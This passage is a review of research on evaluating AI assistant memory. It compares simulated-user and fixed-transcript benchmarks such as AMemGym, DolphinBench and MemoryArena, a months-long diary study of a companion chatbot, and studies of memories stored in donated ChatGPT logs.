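Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with fixed transcripts to find out whether live conversation matters. Every system received the conversations GPT-4.1 had produced as the assistant, then answered the same questions.

Ten memory setups on GPT-4.1-mini ranked differently in live conversation than on fixed transcripts. The setup that scored highest live, at 0.291, came fourth on the fixed transcripts, at 0.253. A developer using the fixed transcripts could also have chosen the wrong settings. Retrieving 30 memories per question worked better than retrieving 10 in live conversation (0.291 against 0.275), but worse on the fixed transcripts (0.253 against 0.273).

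The two rankings still agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same order). With only 20 users, some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. Language models without a memory system changed places less. The main exception among the eight tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which dropped from third to fifth as its score fell from 0.269 to 0.204. Fixed transcripts therefore seem adequate for roughly comparing models but riskier for tuning a memory system, because the system's notes depend on what its own assistant said.

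### The simulated user as an instrument

The quality of a live test depends on its simulated user. Annotators checked AMemGym's simulated user on 748 items and found that it almost never contradicted the hidden state, with a consistency score of 99.2%. Using DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.1 to play the user also made little difference to the results. Neither check shows that the simulator behaves like a person, since two models can be unrealistic in the same ways.

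*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework called realsim to compare simulated users with real ones. The researchers collected about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from computer hardware to mental health, in which someone spent at least four turns on one task. A model summarized each task, such as writing a résumé for a job as an accounts assistant, and seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with a chatbot. The researchers compared the conversations on length, intent, feedback, emotion, personal information, knowledge, language and errors.

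Six of the simulated users were played by general models instructed to act as a person. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each played a generic user and a user with a persona matched to the task. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while these six wrote between 309 and 2,102. The six also disclosed more about their relationships and plans and praised the chatbot much more. Most made fewer language errors than real users. Some also asked for different kinds of help. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to do it.

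Real users leave out context, make mistakes and give little feedback, so Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may overstate how well chatbots perform. The same applies to memory, because a user who explains everything gives the assistant more chances to store a fact. But a wordy user also produces a longer history to search, which could make the test harder.

The study didn't measure how much a chatbot's score changes when real people replace simulated ones, so the size of the bias is unknown. The simulated users also all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to a mix of other, mostly older chatbots, so better replies might explain some of the simulated users' extra praise.

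All three general models revealed personal information in a less realistic pattern when their persona was more detailed and matched the task than when it was generic. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap), the difference from the real pattern rose from 50–58 to 78–92. Memory benchmarks usually give the simulated user a detailed persona, because the assistant needs something to remember.

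UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closer to real behavior on most measures, with a difference of 23 for personal information. It had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the same collection as its training data. It also had its own faults, such as leaving out former clients and coworkers, whom real users do mention, in conversations about job applications.

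AMemGym instructs its simulated user not to volunteer further personal details, which limits oversharing. But it also forbids the user to end the conversation, and its four sample follow-ups all express satisfaction, with openings such as "That's helpful!" The simulated user may therefore never complain about a useless answer.

### Acting on a remembered fact

Other benchmarks keep the conversation simple but change the final task. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can fill in the arguments of a software tool, meaning the values the tool needs to run, such as the city and dates for a hotel search. The user's request refers to these values only indirectly, as in "book that flight", so the assistant has to find them in past sessions.

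To build each of the 400 tasks, the researchers started with a complete tool call based on facts in the history, then had a model write a request that omitted the key values. Another model tried to reconstruct the call from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if that model failed. Experts who reviewed 200 tasks agreed that 91.3% required memory.

The main measure, F1, combines the share of supplied values that were right with the share of required values that the model supplied. Without any retrieval, F1 was 10.0 out of 100. The best search method raised it to 30.7, and giving the model the correct memories raised it to 53.8. Shen and colleagues see retrieval as the main bottleneck because of the 23-point gap between those last two scores. But even with the correct memories, the model was 46 points short of a perfect score, so using them was at least as large a problem.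 Models often invented a plausible value where the user had never given one and the tool's default was correct. They also corrupted long values such as web addresses.

All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and are now old. The test also ends with the tool call, so the assistant doesn't see an error message or a list of unsuitable flights, either of which might prompt it to try again.

*DolphinBench* lets the assistant act in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Notion and GitHub. Its users are three invented professionals, each with several years of history and about 500,000 tokens of messages to the assistant. Morgan, a startup CEO, mentions in January that they still go to Blue Bottle when they are out early enough. Much later, Morgan says they are out early and asks for a small latte for pickup. The assistant passes if it places the order at Blue Bottle.

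The user's messages in the history come from a script, but the assistant writes its own replies as it works through them, so its notes reflect its own behavior. Because the scripted user can't react, an assistant that asked which café Morgan wanted would get no answer and fail, although many people would welcome the question.

To check each of the 600 tasks, the benchmark's developers ran GPT-5.6-Luna twice with the relevant messages and twice without. They kept a task only if the model succeeded both times with the messages and failed both times without them. If the same model fails a task in the full test, that is good evidence of a memory problem, because it had already done the task when given the messages.

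GPT-5.6-Luna, running in the Hermes agent software, completed 65.7% of tasks with the software's built-in memory and 70.7% with Mem0. The company behind Mem0 created the benchmark, so it has an interest in the result, though it has released the full record of every run. Mem0 completed only seven more tasks than the next-best memory system, Hindsight. The underlying model mattered much more than the memory system. Mem0 completed 47.8% of tasks when MiniMax M3 replaced GPT-5.6-Luna. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the best memory system was Honcho, at 35.8%.

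### Continuing a project and combining evidence

Much of the help people want over months has no single correct answer. *RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on generated long-running projects in 11 areas, including fitness, travel planning, novel writing and software design. Each simulated user has several projects at once, spread over about 205 sessions and 269,000 tokens. The 1,415 test questions are the users' next messages within these sessions. A user planning a trip might want to add the West Coast but keep the trip to 12 days, so something already in the plan has to go. Another might only say "This is fantastic!", and the assistant should then propose the next step.

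A model grades how well each reply fits the current state of the project. With GPT-4o writing the replies from stored notes, the best of four memory systems scored 0.567 out of 1. With exactly the right notes, GPT-4o scored 0.804. When Bian and colleagues supplied original sessions instead of notes, Mem0's score rose from 0.514 to 0.609, probably because the sessions contained details its notes had lost. But with perfect retrieval, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.696, so accurate notes were more useful than the original sessions.

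RealMem's questions resemble real requests, but Gemini 2.5 models wrote both sides of the conversations in advance, so the tested assistant's answers don't affect later sessions. If it proposes a poor fitness plan in one session, the transcript of the next still contains a sensible one.

*UTILMEM* requires longer answers that combine evidence from several sessions. Its 1,717 tasks cover studying, personal finance, mental health, fitness and document analysis. For example, a student might ask for a revision plan based on everything they have struggled with in a course. To confirm that a question needs many sessions, *UTILMEM* removed some of the evidence, then more, and had two models compare the answers. It kept the question only if both models found the answer worse each time.

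They also added distractor sessions that share five to ten keywords with the real evidence but serve another purpose. A search for the student's problems with a topic might return an unrelated conversation that uses the same terms. Systems that did well on factual memory benchmarks did much worse here. Even when they retrieved the right sessions, they often failed to combine them or relied on a distractor.

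Grading such answers is difficult because many plans could be good. *UTILMEM* has the model write a reference answer from the relevant sessions alone, gives that answer 10 points and scores other answers against it. This isolates the harm done by imperfect memory, but the reference gets 10 points even if its plan is mediocre.

### Tasks that depend on earlier tasks

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how errors build up. It contains 701 tasks for agents, which carry out tasks instead of chatting. Each task is a chain of about seven steps, and each step has its own session. The agent acts, receives the results and carries its own memory into the next session.

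In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. According to the instructions for the last purchase, compact soundbars need an articulating mount and don't work with a low-profile one. GPT-5-mini chose the right mount when it had the whole history. With keyword search, it found the compatibility rules but not the record of which soundbar it had bought, and it ordered the wrong mount.

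According to He and colleagues, agents with nearly perfect results on LoCoMo did poorly on these tasks. The table shows the range of success rates across 13 setups, which include memory systems, retrieval and models given the full history.

| Type of task | Tasks | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping for compatible products | 150 | 0–12% |
| Planning a group trip | 270 | 0% |
| Web research with added conditions | 221 | 2–28% |
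| Mathematics from research papers | 40 | 11–25% |
| Physics from research papers | 20 | 25–60% |

Agents often completed many of the steps. In shopping, models with the full history bought 43 to 79% of the items correctly but rarely got all six right. Dedicated memory systems weren't reliably better than giving the model the full history. They helped in web research, where the records were longest, but none completed a shopping task.

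In one web research task, an early error carried through to the final answer. The agent first had to find a person who had earned their bachelor's degree and postgraduate degrees at different universities, and it chose Barack Obama. It then tried to fit each new condition to Obama, including one about a scientific paper with a geobiologist among its authors, and gave him as its final answer with 95% confidence. The benchmark's design contributed to the error, since thousands of people satisfy the first condition. But a careful researcher would have kept the choice open, and the agent's memory recorded the guess as a finding.

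Poor memory only partly explains these low scores. He et al. also gave agents the correct results of all earlier steps, with short descriptions of how to reach them. The success rate rose by 16 points in mathematics, to about 42%, but by 5 points or less in shopping, travel and web research. Most of the remaining failures must come from the difficulty of the tasks. A high LoCoMo score therefore doesn't predict success on long tasks whose steps depend on each other, and an agent that fails them may still have a good memory.

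Very hard tasks also make it difficult to rank memory systems. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and gave partial credit for each condition met. The memory methods all scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, too close together to show which was best.

### Realism against repeatability, cost and length

The six benchmarks differ in which parts of an interaction are live.

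| Benchmark | User's side | Assistant's earlier replies | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMemGym | Fixed openings, then a simulated user | Its own | Choosing the right advice |
| Mem2ActBench | Fixed | Fixed | Correct values in a tool call |
| RealMem | Fixed | Fixed | A reply that fits the project |
| *UTILMEM* | Fixed | Fixed | A long answer close to a reference |
| *DolphinBench* | Fixed | Its own | Correct actions in simulated apps |
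| MemoryArena | Fixed instructions, live results | Its own | Completing linked tasks |

Researchers can write a fixed transcript once and reuse it for every system, but in a live test each assistant has to produce its own history. The simulated user adds little to the cost. In AMemGym, it costs about $0.17 per user with GPT-4.1, compared with about $13 for running GPT-4.1 as the assistant. Processing long histories with an agent costs more. A full run of *DolphinBench* cost between $61 and $1,831, depending on the model and software. MemoryArena describes testing many agents on its 4,850 steps as impractical. Experts also spent 8 to 10 hours writing each of its mathematics and physics tasks.

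The expense also limits how long the conversations can be. AMemGym's standard conversations run from 60,000 to 140,000 tokens per user, while BEAM's fixed conversations reach 10 million. *DolphinBench* has 500,000 tokens of user messages alone, but only because it reuses the same user messages for every assistant.

Live histories also differ between assistants, which makes scores harder to compare. In AMemGym, a talkative assistant produces a longer history and then has more text to search. Scores change little when the same model repeats the test. When Cheng and colleagues ran four models five times each, the standard deviation of the memory score was between 0.003 and 0.010. That stability depends on the fixed openings and predetermined life events, which keep the correct answers the same in every run. The test would be more realistic if bad advice could injure the simulated runner, but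 each run would then need its own answer key.

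## What happens when people use an assistant for months

A simulated user can't get tired of repeating things to an assistant, so researchers have to give real people assistants that differ in memory and ask their opinion to find out whether they notice better memory. Sumida and colleagues did this in their diary study from November 2025 to February 2026.

Forty people kept a diary by chatting with "Luke", a friendly companion running on GPT-4.1-mini. They could write about anything and rated each session from 1 to 7. In each of the 1,872 sessions, Luke had one of seven kinds of memory, which the researchers assigned at random. In the simplest version, the model received only a summary of earlier conversations, limited to 150 words. In three versions, it also received the most important 10% or 50% of the earlier messages, or all of them. In the other three, a search of the same pools of messages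 returned the ten most relevant.

The researchers also ran all seven versions on LoCoMo and two sets of real conversations. Average accuracy on these existing benchmarks ranged from 19.7% with only the summary to 70.1% with the whole history. But users' satisfaction hardly differed between versions. Measured against each user's own average, it stayed within 0.06 standard deviations of its level with only the summary.

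Users gave higher ratings when Luke's replies were longer or contained more names of specific people, places and things, so the ratings weren't just noise. The study was also large enough to rule out a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the summary and any other version. But it had only about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed.

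### Facts the model knew but left out

To study how Luke used its memory, Sumida and colleagues collected 72 moments when users referred to earlier conversations. In 10 of them, the user asked a direct question such as "Do you remember…?" In the other 62, the user mentioned in passing something they had already told Luke or that Luke had suggested. The researchers wrote three to five questions about the facts behind each moment, 316 in total.

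They then tested each version of the memory by having the model answer the questions directly and also write an ordinary reply to the user's message. A model grader checked how many of the facts appeared in the reply. It separately checked whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, which is their measure of natural integration.

| What the model received | Existing benchmarks | Direct questions about the diary | Facts used in replies | Natural integration | Satisfaction |
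|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7% | 44.9% | 7.9% | 23.6% | +0.02 |
| Summary and 10% of messages | 40.4% | 53.0% | 5.6% | 25.0% | +0.05 |
| Summary and 50% of messages | 65.9% | 72.4% | 7.2% | 25.0% | +0.02 |
| Summary and all messages | 70.1% | 78.8% | 7.9% | 22.2% | −0.04 |
| Summary and search of 10% | 40.6% | 49.2% | 7.0% | 27.8% | +0.04 |
| Summary and search of 50% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 25.0% | −0.04 |
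| Summary and search of all | 63.7% | 62.2% | 7.3% | 26.4% | −0.02 |

With the whole history, the model answered 78.8% of the direct questions correctly but used only 7.9% of the same facts in its replies. This 71-point gap, the study's best-known result, exaggerates the problem, because Luke was told to reply in one or two sentences and no sensible reply of that length would include four or five remembered facts. When a user planned to relax to music Luke had recommended, the researchers' example of an ideal reply named only one of the five artists.

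Natural integration is a fairer measure because a reply needs to show only some memory of the topic. When the model had the whole history, it still managed this in only 22.2% of moments. Sumida and colleagues sorted those 72 replies by type. In 28, the model ignored the reference and answered with general sympathy. In 19 it recalled only the gist, and in 17 it made up details. It used the earlier conversation correctly in six and said it didn't remember in two.

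One user told Luke about a trip to Vienna that had followed a plan they had made together, and Luke responded warmly and named a restaurant. Another asked about an earlier conversation on Brittany, and Luke said they had never discussed it. Across the seven versions, replies showed memory about half the time when users asked directly about something from the past and about a fifth of the time when they only mentioned it in passing, though there were only ten direct requests.

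The researchers also had the model list, in a separate step, details from the history that seemed relevant to the user's message, then gave it this list when it wrote its reply. The list contained the right facts in 48 cases, but the reply left them out in 37 of those. Better retrieval alone would therefore have helped little with this model.

The rate of natural integration is uncertain because it depends heavily on the grader. GPT-5.4-nano, which produced the published scores, accepted about 25% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies, while the larger GPT-5.4 accepted 76% of the same replies. Human annotators also disagreed in a first check, where one accepted 72.2% of the replies and another 22.5%. Two new annotators, who first discussed worked examples, accepted 55.4% and 51.8% of a sample of 56. Comparisons between versions are more reliable than the rates because the same grader marked all the versions.

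### Newer models and dedicated memory systems

GPT-4.1-mini was already a small model when the study began, so Sumida and colleagues replayed the moments with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having the whole history instead of the summary raised the share of direct questions GPT-5.5 answered from 50.0% to 82.9%, and Gemini's share from 37.9% to 72.3%. Natural integration was higher than for GPT-4.1-mini, at 49 to 58% for GPT-5.5 and 30 to 37% for Gemini, but giving either model more history made little difference to it and didn't raise it steadily.

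Two dedicated memory systems improved natural integration. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the replies, it reached 58.3% with Mem0 and 56.9% with Letta, a system in which the model searches its own archive. But Mem0 answered only 41.5% of the direct questions correctly, fewer than the summary alone. Mem0 would therefore rank last of these nine setups on a benchmark of direct questions, although its replies showed memory more than twice as often as those from any version with only a summary or the whole history. Letta's replies are harder to compare with Luke's because Letta uses its own instructions to the model.

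Some of these gains may come from the grader. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to check for references to earlier conversations and work in specific details, its score for natural integration rose from 47.9% to 72.6% with the whole history. The score also rose by 16.4 points when the model had only the summary, which usually lacked those details. Sumida and colleagues suspect that the grader gives higher scores for phrases such as "As you mentioned", even when the response shows little real memory. This bias could also have raised the scores of Mem0 and Letta.

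No user saw the replies from the newer models or memory systems, so the replays can show that a system recognizes more references, but not that people would like it better.

### Why satisfaction stayed flat

The experiment changed how much information the model had but not how often it used that information. Natural integration stayed between 22 and 28% in every version. If Luke missed about three-quarters of users' references in all of them, users had little reason to rate the versions differently, so the similar ratings are weak evidence that users don't care about memory.

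Every version included the summary, so the results apply only to memory beyond the summary. A version of Luke with no memory of previous days might have received much lower ratings. The summaries averaged 127 words and rarely contained the facts behind the 72 moments, but they would usually have mentioned that the user had a sick child or was planning a trip, which may be enough for a friendly chat.

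Because the version changed from one session to the next, the study couldn't measure effects that build up over time. Each user had an average of about six sessions with each version. Someone whose assistant remembers well for four months may come to trust it, tell it more and stop repeating background information. In this study, everyone used the same unpredictable mixture, and a user who saw Luke forget things on Monday would probably expect the same on Tuesday, even if the version had changed.

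The main analysis covered 29 of the 40 users. The researchers excluded nine for giving nearly the same rating every time and two for template-like or pasted AI text. The result was the same with all 40 users included. The type of assistant matters more than these exclusions, because a diary companion can still be pleasant to talk to after forgetting a holiday, but an assistant that forgets a project's budget has failed at its job. Also, 37 of the 40 users were women, and all 40 knew they were taking part in a study.

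Some evidence suggests that users value memory when they ask for it. Sumida and colleagues looked at 48 rated sessions in which a user had referred to the past. In the 11 where Luke's reply showed memory, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher than in the other 37. Satisfaction had no clear relation to how well the model could answer direct questions about the same facts.

The evidence for this link is weak. The 48 sessions came from only 16 users, and the usual statistical model gives a p-value of 0.082. A simpler correlation gives 0.046, but that rises to 0.088 if one session, in which Luke picked up only one of the user's three references to the past, counts as a failure. A test that shuffles results within each user gives 0.23. Nobody assigned success and failure at random, either, so users may have written clearer messages on days when they were already in a good mood.

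Even if the link is real, it would barely affect average satisfaction, because the 48 sessions make up only 3.8% of the 1,270 in the main analysis. If better memory turned all 48 from failures into successes, the average would rise by 0.038 × 0.56, or about 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too little for this study to detect. Users could therefore care a good deal about memory on the few occasions when they rely on it, even though average ratings stay flat.

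Luke also brought up the past unprompted in 66 confirmed cases. Most of these reminders were accurate, but they weren't associated with higher ratings, and users continued the topic only about 30% of the time. Timing may matter more than accuracy. When one user said good night, Luke started talking about how exhausted she was from caring for her sick son. In eight sessions with badly timed reminders like this, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below average, though with so few cases this could be chance.

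### How much use it takes to find a test question

The 1.4% of user messages that involved memory covers 147 moments the researchers confirmed, of which 66 were Luke's reminders and 8 were users reacting to being remembered. Users themselves called on Luke's memory only 73 times in 10,795 messages, or about once in 150. The researchers later dropped one of the 73 because the user had pasted in AI text, leaving 72 in the benchmark.

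The contrast with the 15 to 24% in four earlier benchmarks needs some care, because those figures are the number of test questions divided by the number of user messages. Designers can write as many questions about a history as they like, without waiting for a user to raise them. By the same measure, LongMemEval is at 0.4%, because it asks only one question about each history. The percentages therefore don't show that any benchmark misjudged how often people refer to the past.

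In the diary study, there was one usable moment for every 26 sessions. A benchmark with 500 such moments, the size of LongMemEval, would need

500 × 1,872 / 72 = 13,000 sessions.

At about 47 sessions per person, that would take roughly 280 people using the assistant for four months. At the study's rate of 12,000 yen each (about $80), paying them would cost around $22,000, not counting the models or the annotators. The original 40 people would need 28 months, and the moments would still reflect only their habits.

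Testing the link with satisfaction would take even more sessions. Only 48 had both a user reference and a rating that the researchers considered reliable, so getting 500 like them would require about 19,500 sessions, or more than 400 people. These estimates cover only obvious references. Finding less obvious ones, such as a dessert request that depends on an old remark about allergies, would mean comparing each message with everything the user had said before.

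### What other real records lack

Researchers can collect long conversations in less time by having people talk more often. In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 and had each of them chat with two partners through a messaging app. Participants had to send their partner at least 50 messages a day. The ten conversations lasted 16 to 21 days and averaged about 17,000 tokens, and separate annotators wrote 728 questions about what the participants said.

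REALTALK is similar enough to LoCoMo that the two can be used to compare real and generated text. The real pairs in REALTALK gradually became closer and expressed a wide range of emotions. LoCoMo's invented speakers often sounded intimate from the start, stayed mostly positive and showed too much empathy. Real people also behaved differently with different partners, while the models varied little even when they had different personas.

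These differences had little effect on how the memory setups ranked. Sumida and colleagues tested their seven versions on both datasets, and the published scores put them in the same order except for two near the bottom that changed places, a rank correlation of 0.96. Scores were lower on the real conversations, at 55.4% with the whole history compared with 69.7% on LoCoMo, though the questions may also have been harder. The similar ranking is better evidence for synthetic text than a model's rating of how natural it sounds. But the test was easy, because the seven versions differed mainly in how much of the history they could reach, and both datasets used direct questions.

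Like LoCoMo, REALTALK has no assistant in it, and three weeks is too short for many facts to become outdated.

Shopping records cover much longer periods. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used years of public Amazon reviews, about 400,000 tokens per user. Models had to predict a user's next rating, rank products the user might like, write a title for a review or write the whole review. Given the full record of a user's book reviews, GPT-5's rating predictions were off by 0.33 stars on average.

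The data also show which parts of a person's history help predict their preferences in another area. When GPT-5 predicted ratings for home and kitchen products, its average error fell from 0.43 stars without history to 0.30 with the same user's electronics reviews. Book reviews helped much less. Generated users can't provide reliable evidence of this kind, because the links between their tastes come from the generator.

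But Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing their results as a measure of user satisfaction. No user received a recommendation or rated a model's answer. The scores measure how closely a model reproduced what the person had chosen or written, using word overlap for the reviews. An assistant could imitate someone's reviews very well without helping them choose a book. The records contain no requests, no earlier advice and no replies from an assistant.

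*MobileMem* (2026), from the phone maker OPPO and the research community OpenKG, covers a year of phone use. The full paper shows that little of the text is real, although the workshop abstract describes *MobileMem* as "constructed from real user trajectories". The main version draws on two volunteers. The researchers recorded which apps the volunteers used, along with details such as location and network status, but left out what they read or wrote to protect their privacy. Models then generated the notes, calendar entries and conversations with an assistant.

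A second version, with images, started from interviews with eight volunteers and added eight invented people. Models again wrote the conversations, and image generators made the photos. *MobileMem* may have more realistic patterns of app use than a fully invented benchmark, but as evidence of what people say to an assistant over a year, it is still a synthetic benchmark.

### Donated chats and stored memories

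Many people already have years of conversations with ChatGPT, which they can download and give to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes InVivoGPT, a collection of 138,000 conversations from 300 donors between December 2022 and January 2026. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

If users referred to the past as often as people did in the diary study, the two collections would contain about 5,300 and 7,800 usable moments. The true numbers could be quite different, because someone asking for homework help may have less reason to mention the past than someone keeping a diary. Still, donated logs are the only source here that is clearly large enough to supply a benchmark of 500 real moments without a new study.

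Researchers have so far used these logs to examine what ChatGPT stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 memories from InVivoGPT donors. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. A model grader classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said and 14% as reasonable inferences. It found weak or no support for the other 9%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that the grader didn't have access to.

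A memory can match the conversation and still mislead the assistant later. One entry recorded that a user was preparing for a job interview, which was true but would soon be out of date. Another user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored that they liked Nirvana. That is a sensible guess, but the user could have been asking for a friend's party. Dash and colleagues compared memories with what users had already said, so they didn't measure how many became wrong afterwards.

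Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern in 7,051 memories from the four-country collection, with more than 95% saved without a request. They also report that ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting traits, such as storing that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". But their counts don't suggest that ChatGPT favored symptoms when saving memories, since symptoms made up 16% of the health information in the conversations and only 4% of that in memory.

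Planted facts make products easier to compare, because researchers know exactly what an assistant could have stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) gave commercial assistants invented personal details without asking them to remember anything. ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the details and Claude 31.3%. A user who had the same conversations with both could therefore find that one remembered far more about them. But storing more isn't necessarily better, because many of the details were sensitive.

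None of these studies measured whether an assistant used its memories well. Donors didn't rate each session, and nobody assigned them different kinds of memory at random. If people with many stored memories are happier with ChatGPT, the memories may be helping, or those people may have more memories because they like ChatGPT and use it often. The downloads do include any ratings users gave to replies, which could give researchers a limited measure of satisfaction. To build a benchmark, researchers would also have to work out what was true at the time of each request, which is the difficulty that led many designers to use synthetic histories.

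### Consent, payment and what people leave out

Researchers need permission to publish private conversations, and asking for it can change what people write. The diary users agreed in advance to have their chats published, and Sumida and colleagues told them to share only what they were comfortable making public. The researchers later removed names, workplaces and other identifying details. Users could withdraw during the first month, and one did.

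People writing a diary for publication probably leave out some of the subjects where memory matters most, such as an illness, a debt or a conflict at work. By contrast, Zaman and Hoque's classifier found personal health information in about a fifth of the donated conversations. That broad count includes people who gave their age or job as background to a health question, but it suggests how much a more guarded group of users might hold back.

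Donors wrote most of their messages before any researcher asked for them, so the studies had little influence on what they said. They could still decline to take part or delete conversations before donating. Removing personal details also makes the data less useful for memory research. In the four-country collection, software replaced names and places with general labels, and if two friends have the same label, researchers can't tell whether the assistant confused them. Donors may still be identifiable after this, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studies what the remaining text can reveal about them.

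Payment affects how people use an assistant as well as who takes part. The diary users had a contract to chat for at least an hour and write about 2,000 words a month. Over the four months, they went from 13.4 sessions a month to 10.3, while the average session grew from 152 words to 245. Sumida and colleagues consider this consistent with deeper engagement, but the same change would be expected if users had found that fewer, longer sessions were the easiest way to reach 2,000 words.

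The contract also prevented the study from observing whether people would stop using the assistant because of its poor memory, which is the strongest reaction they could have. InVivoGPT has the same gap because its donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use to qualify. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT after two weeks because it kept forgetting things would appear in neither dataset.

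### Models that change before the results arrive

A study lasting months also risks describing an assistant that people no longer use. Sumida and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4.1-mini throughout, which made the sessions comparable. But that version dates from April 2025, and when they published their results in August 2026, they were already comparing it with GPT-5.5.

Replaying the 72 moments on a newer model keeps part of the study useful. But the diary then becomes a fixed transcript, so the newer model has to continue from Luke's earlier replies and mistakes.

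Donated logs have the opposite problem, because the assistant changed while people were using it. The four-country collection covers models from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o to the GPT-5 family. If a donor repeats less background information in 2026 than in 2023, the cause could be a better model, the introduction of memory or the donor's growing experience. The logs record which model wrote each reply, but the donors didn't switch models at random times, so the effects are hard to separate. Zaman and Hoque's data end in February 2026, before OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, so their results describe the earlier system.

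A new deployment study could randomly assign each person a model and a memory system, and keep them on that combination for months. This would show whether a better model or a better memory helps users more, and give trust and frustration time to develop. The study would need many more people than the diary study because each person could test only one combination, and the company would have to keep the older model available until the end.
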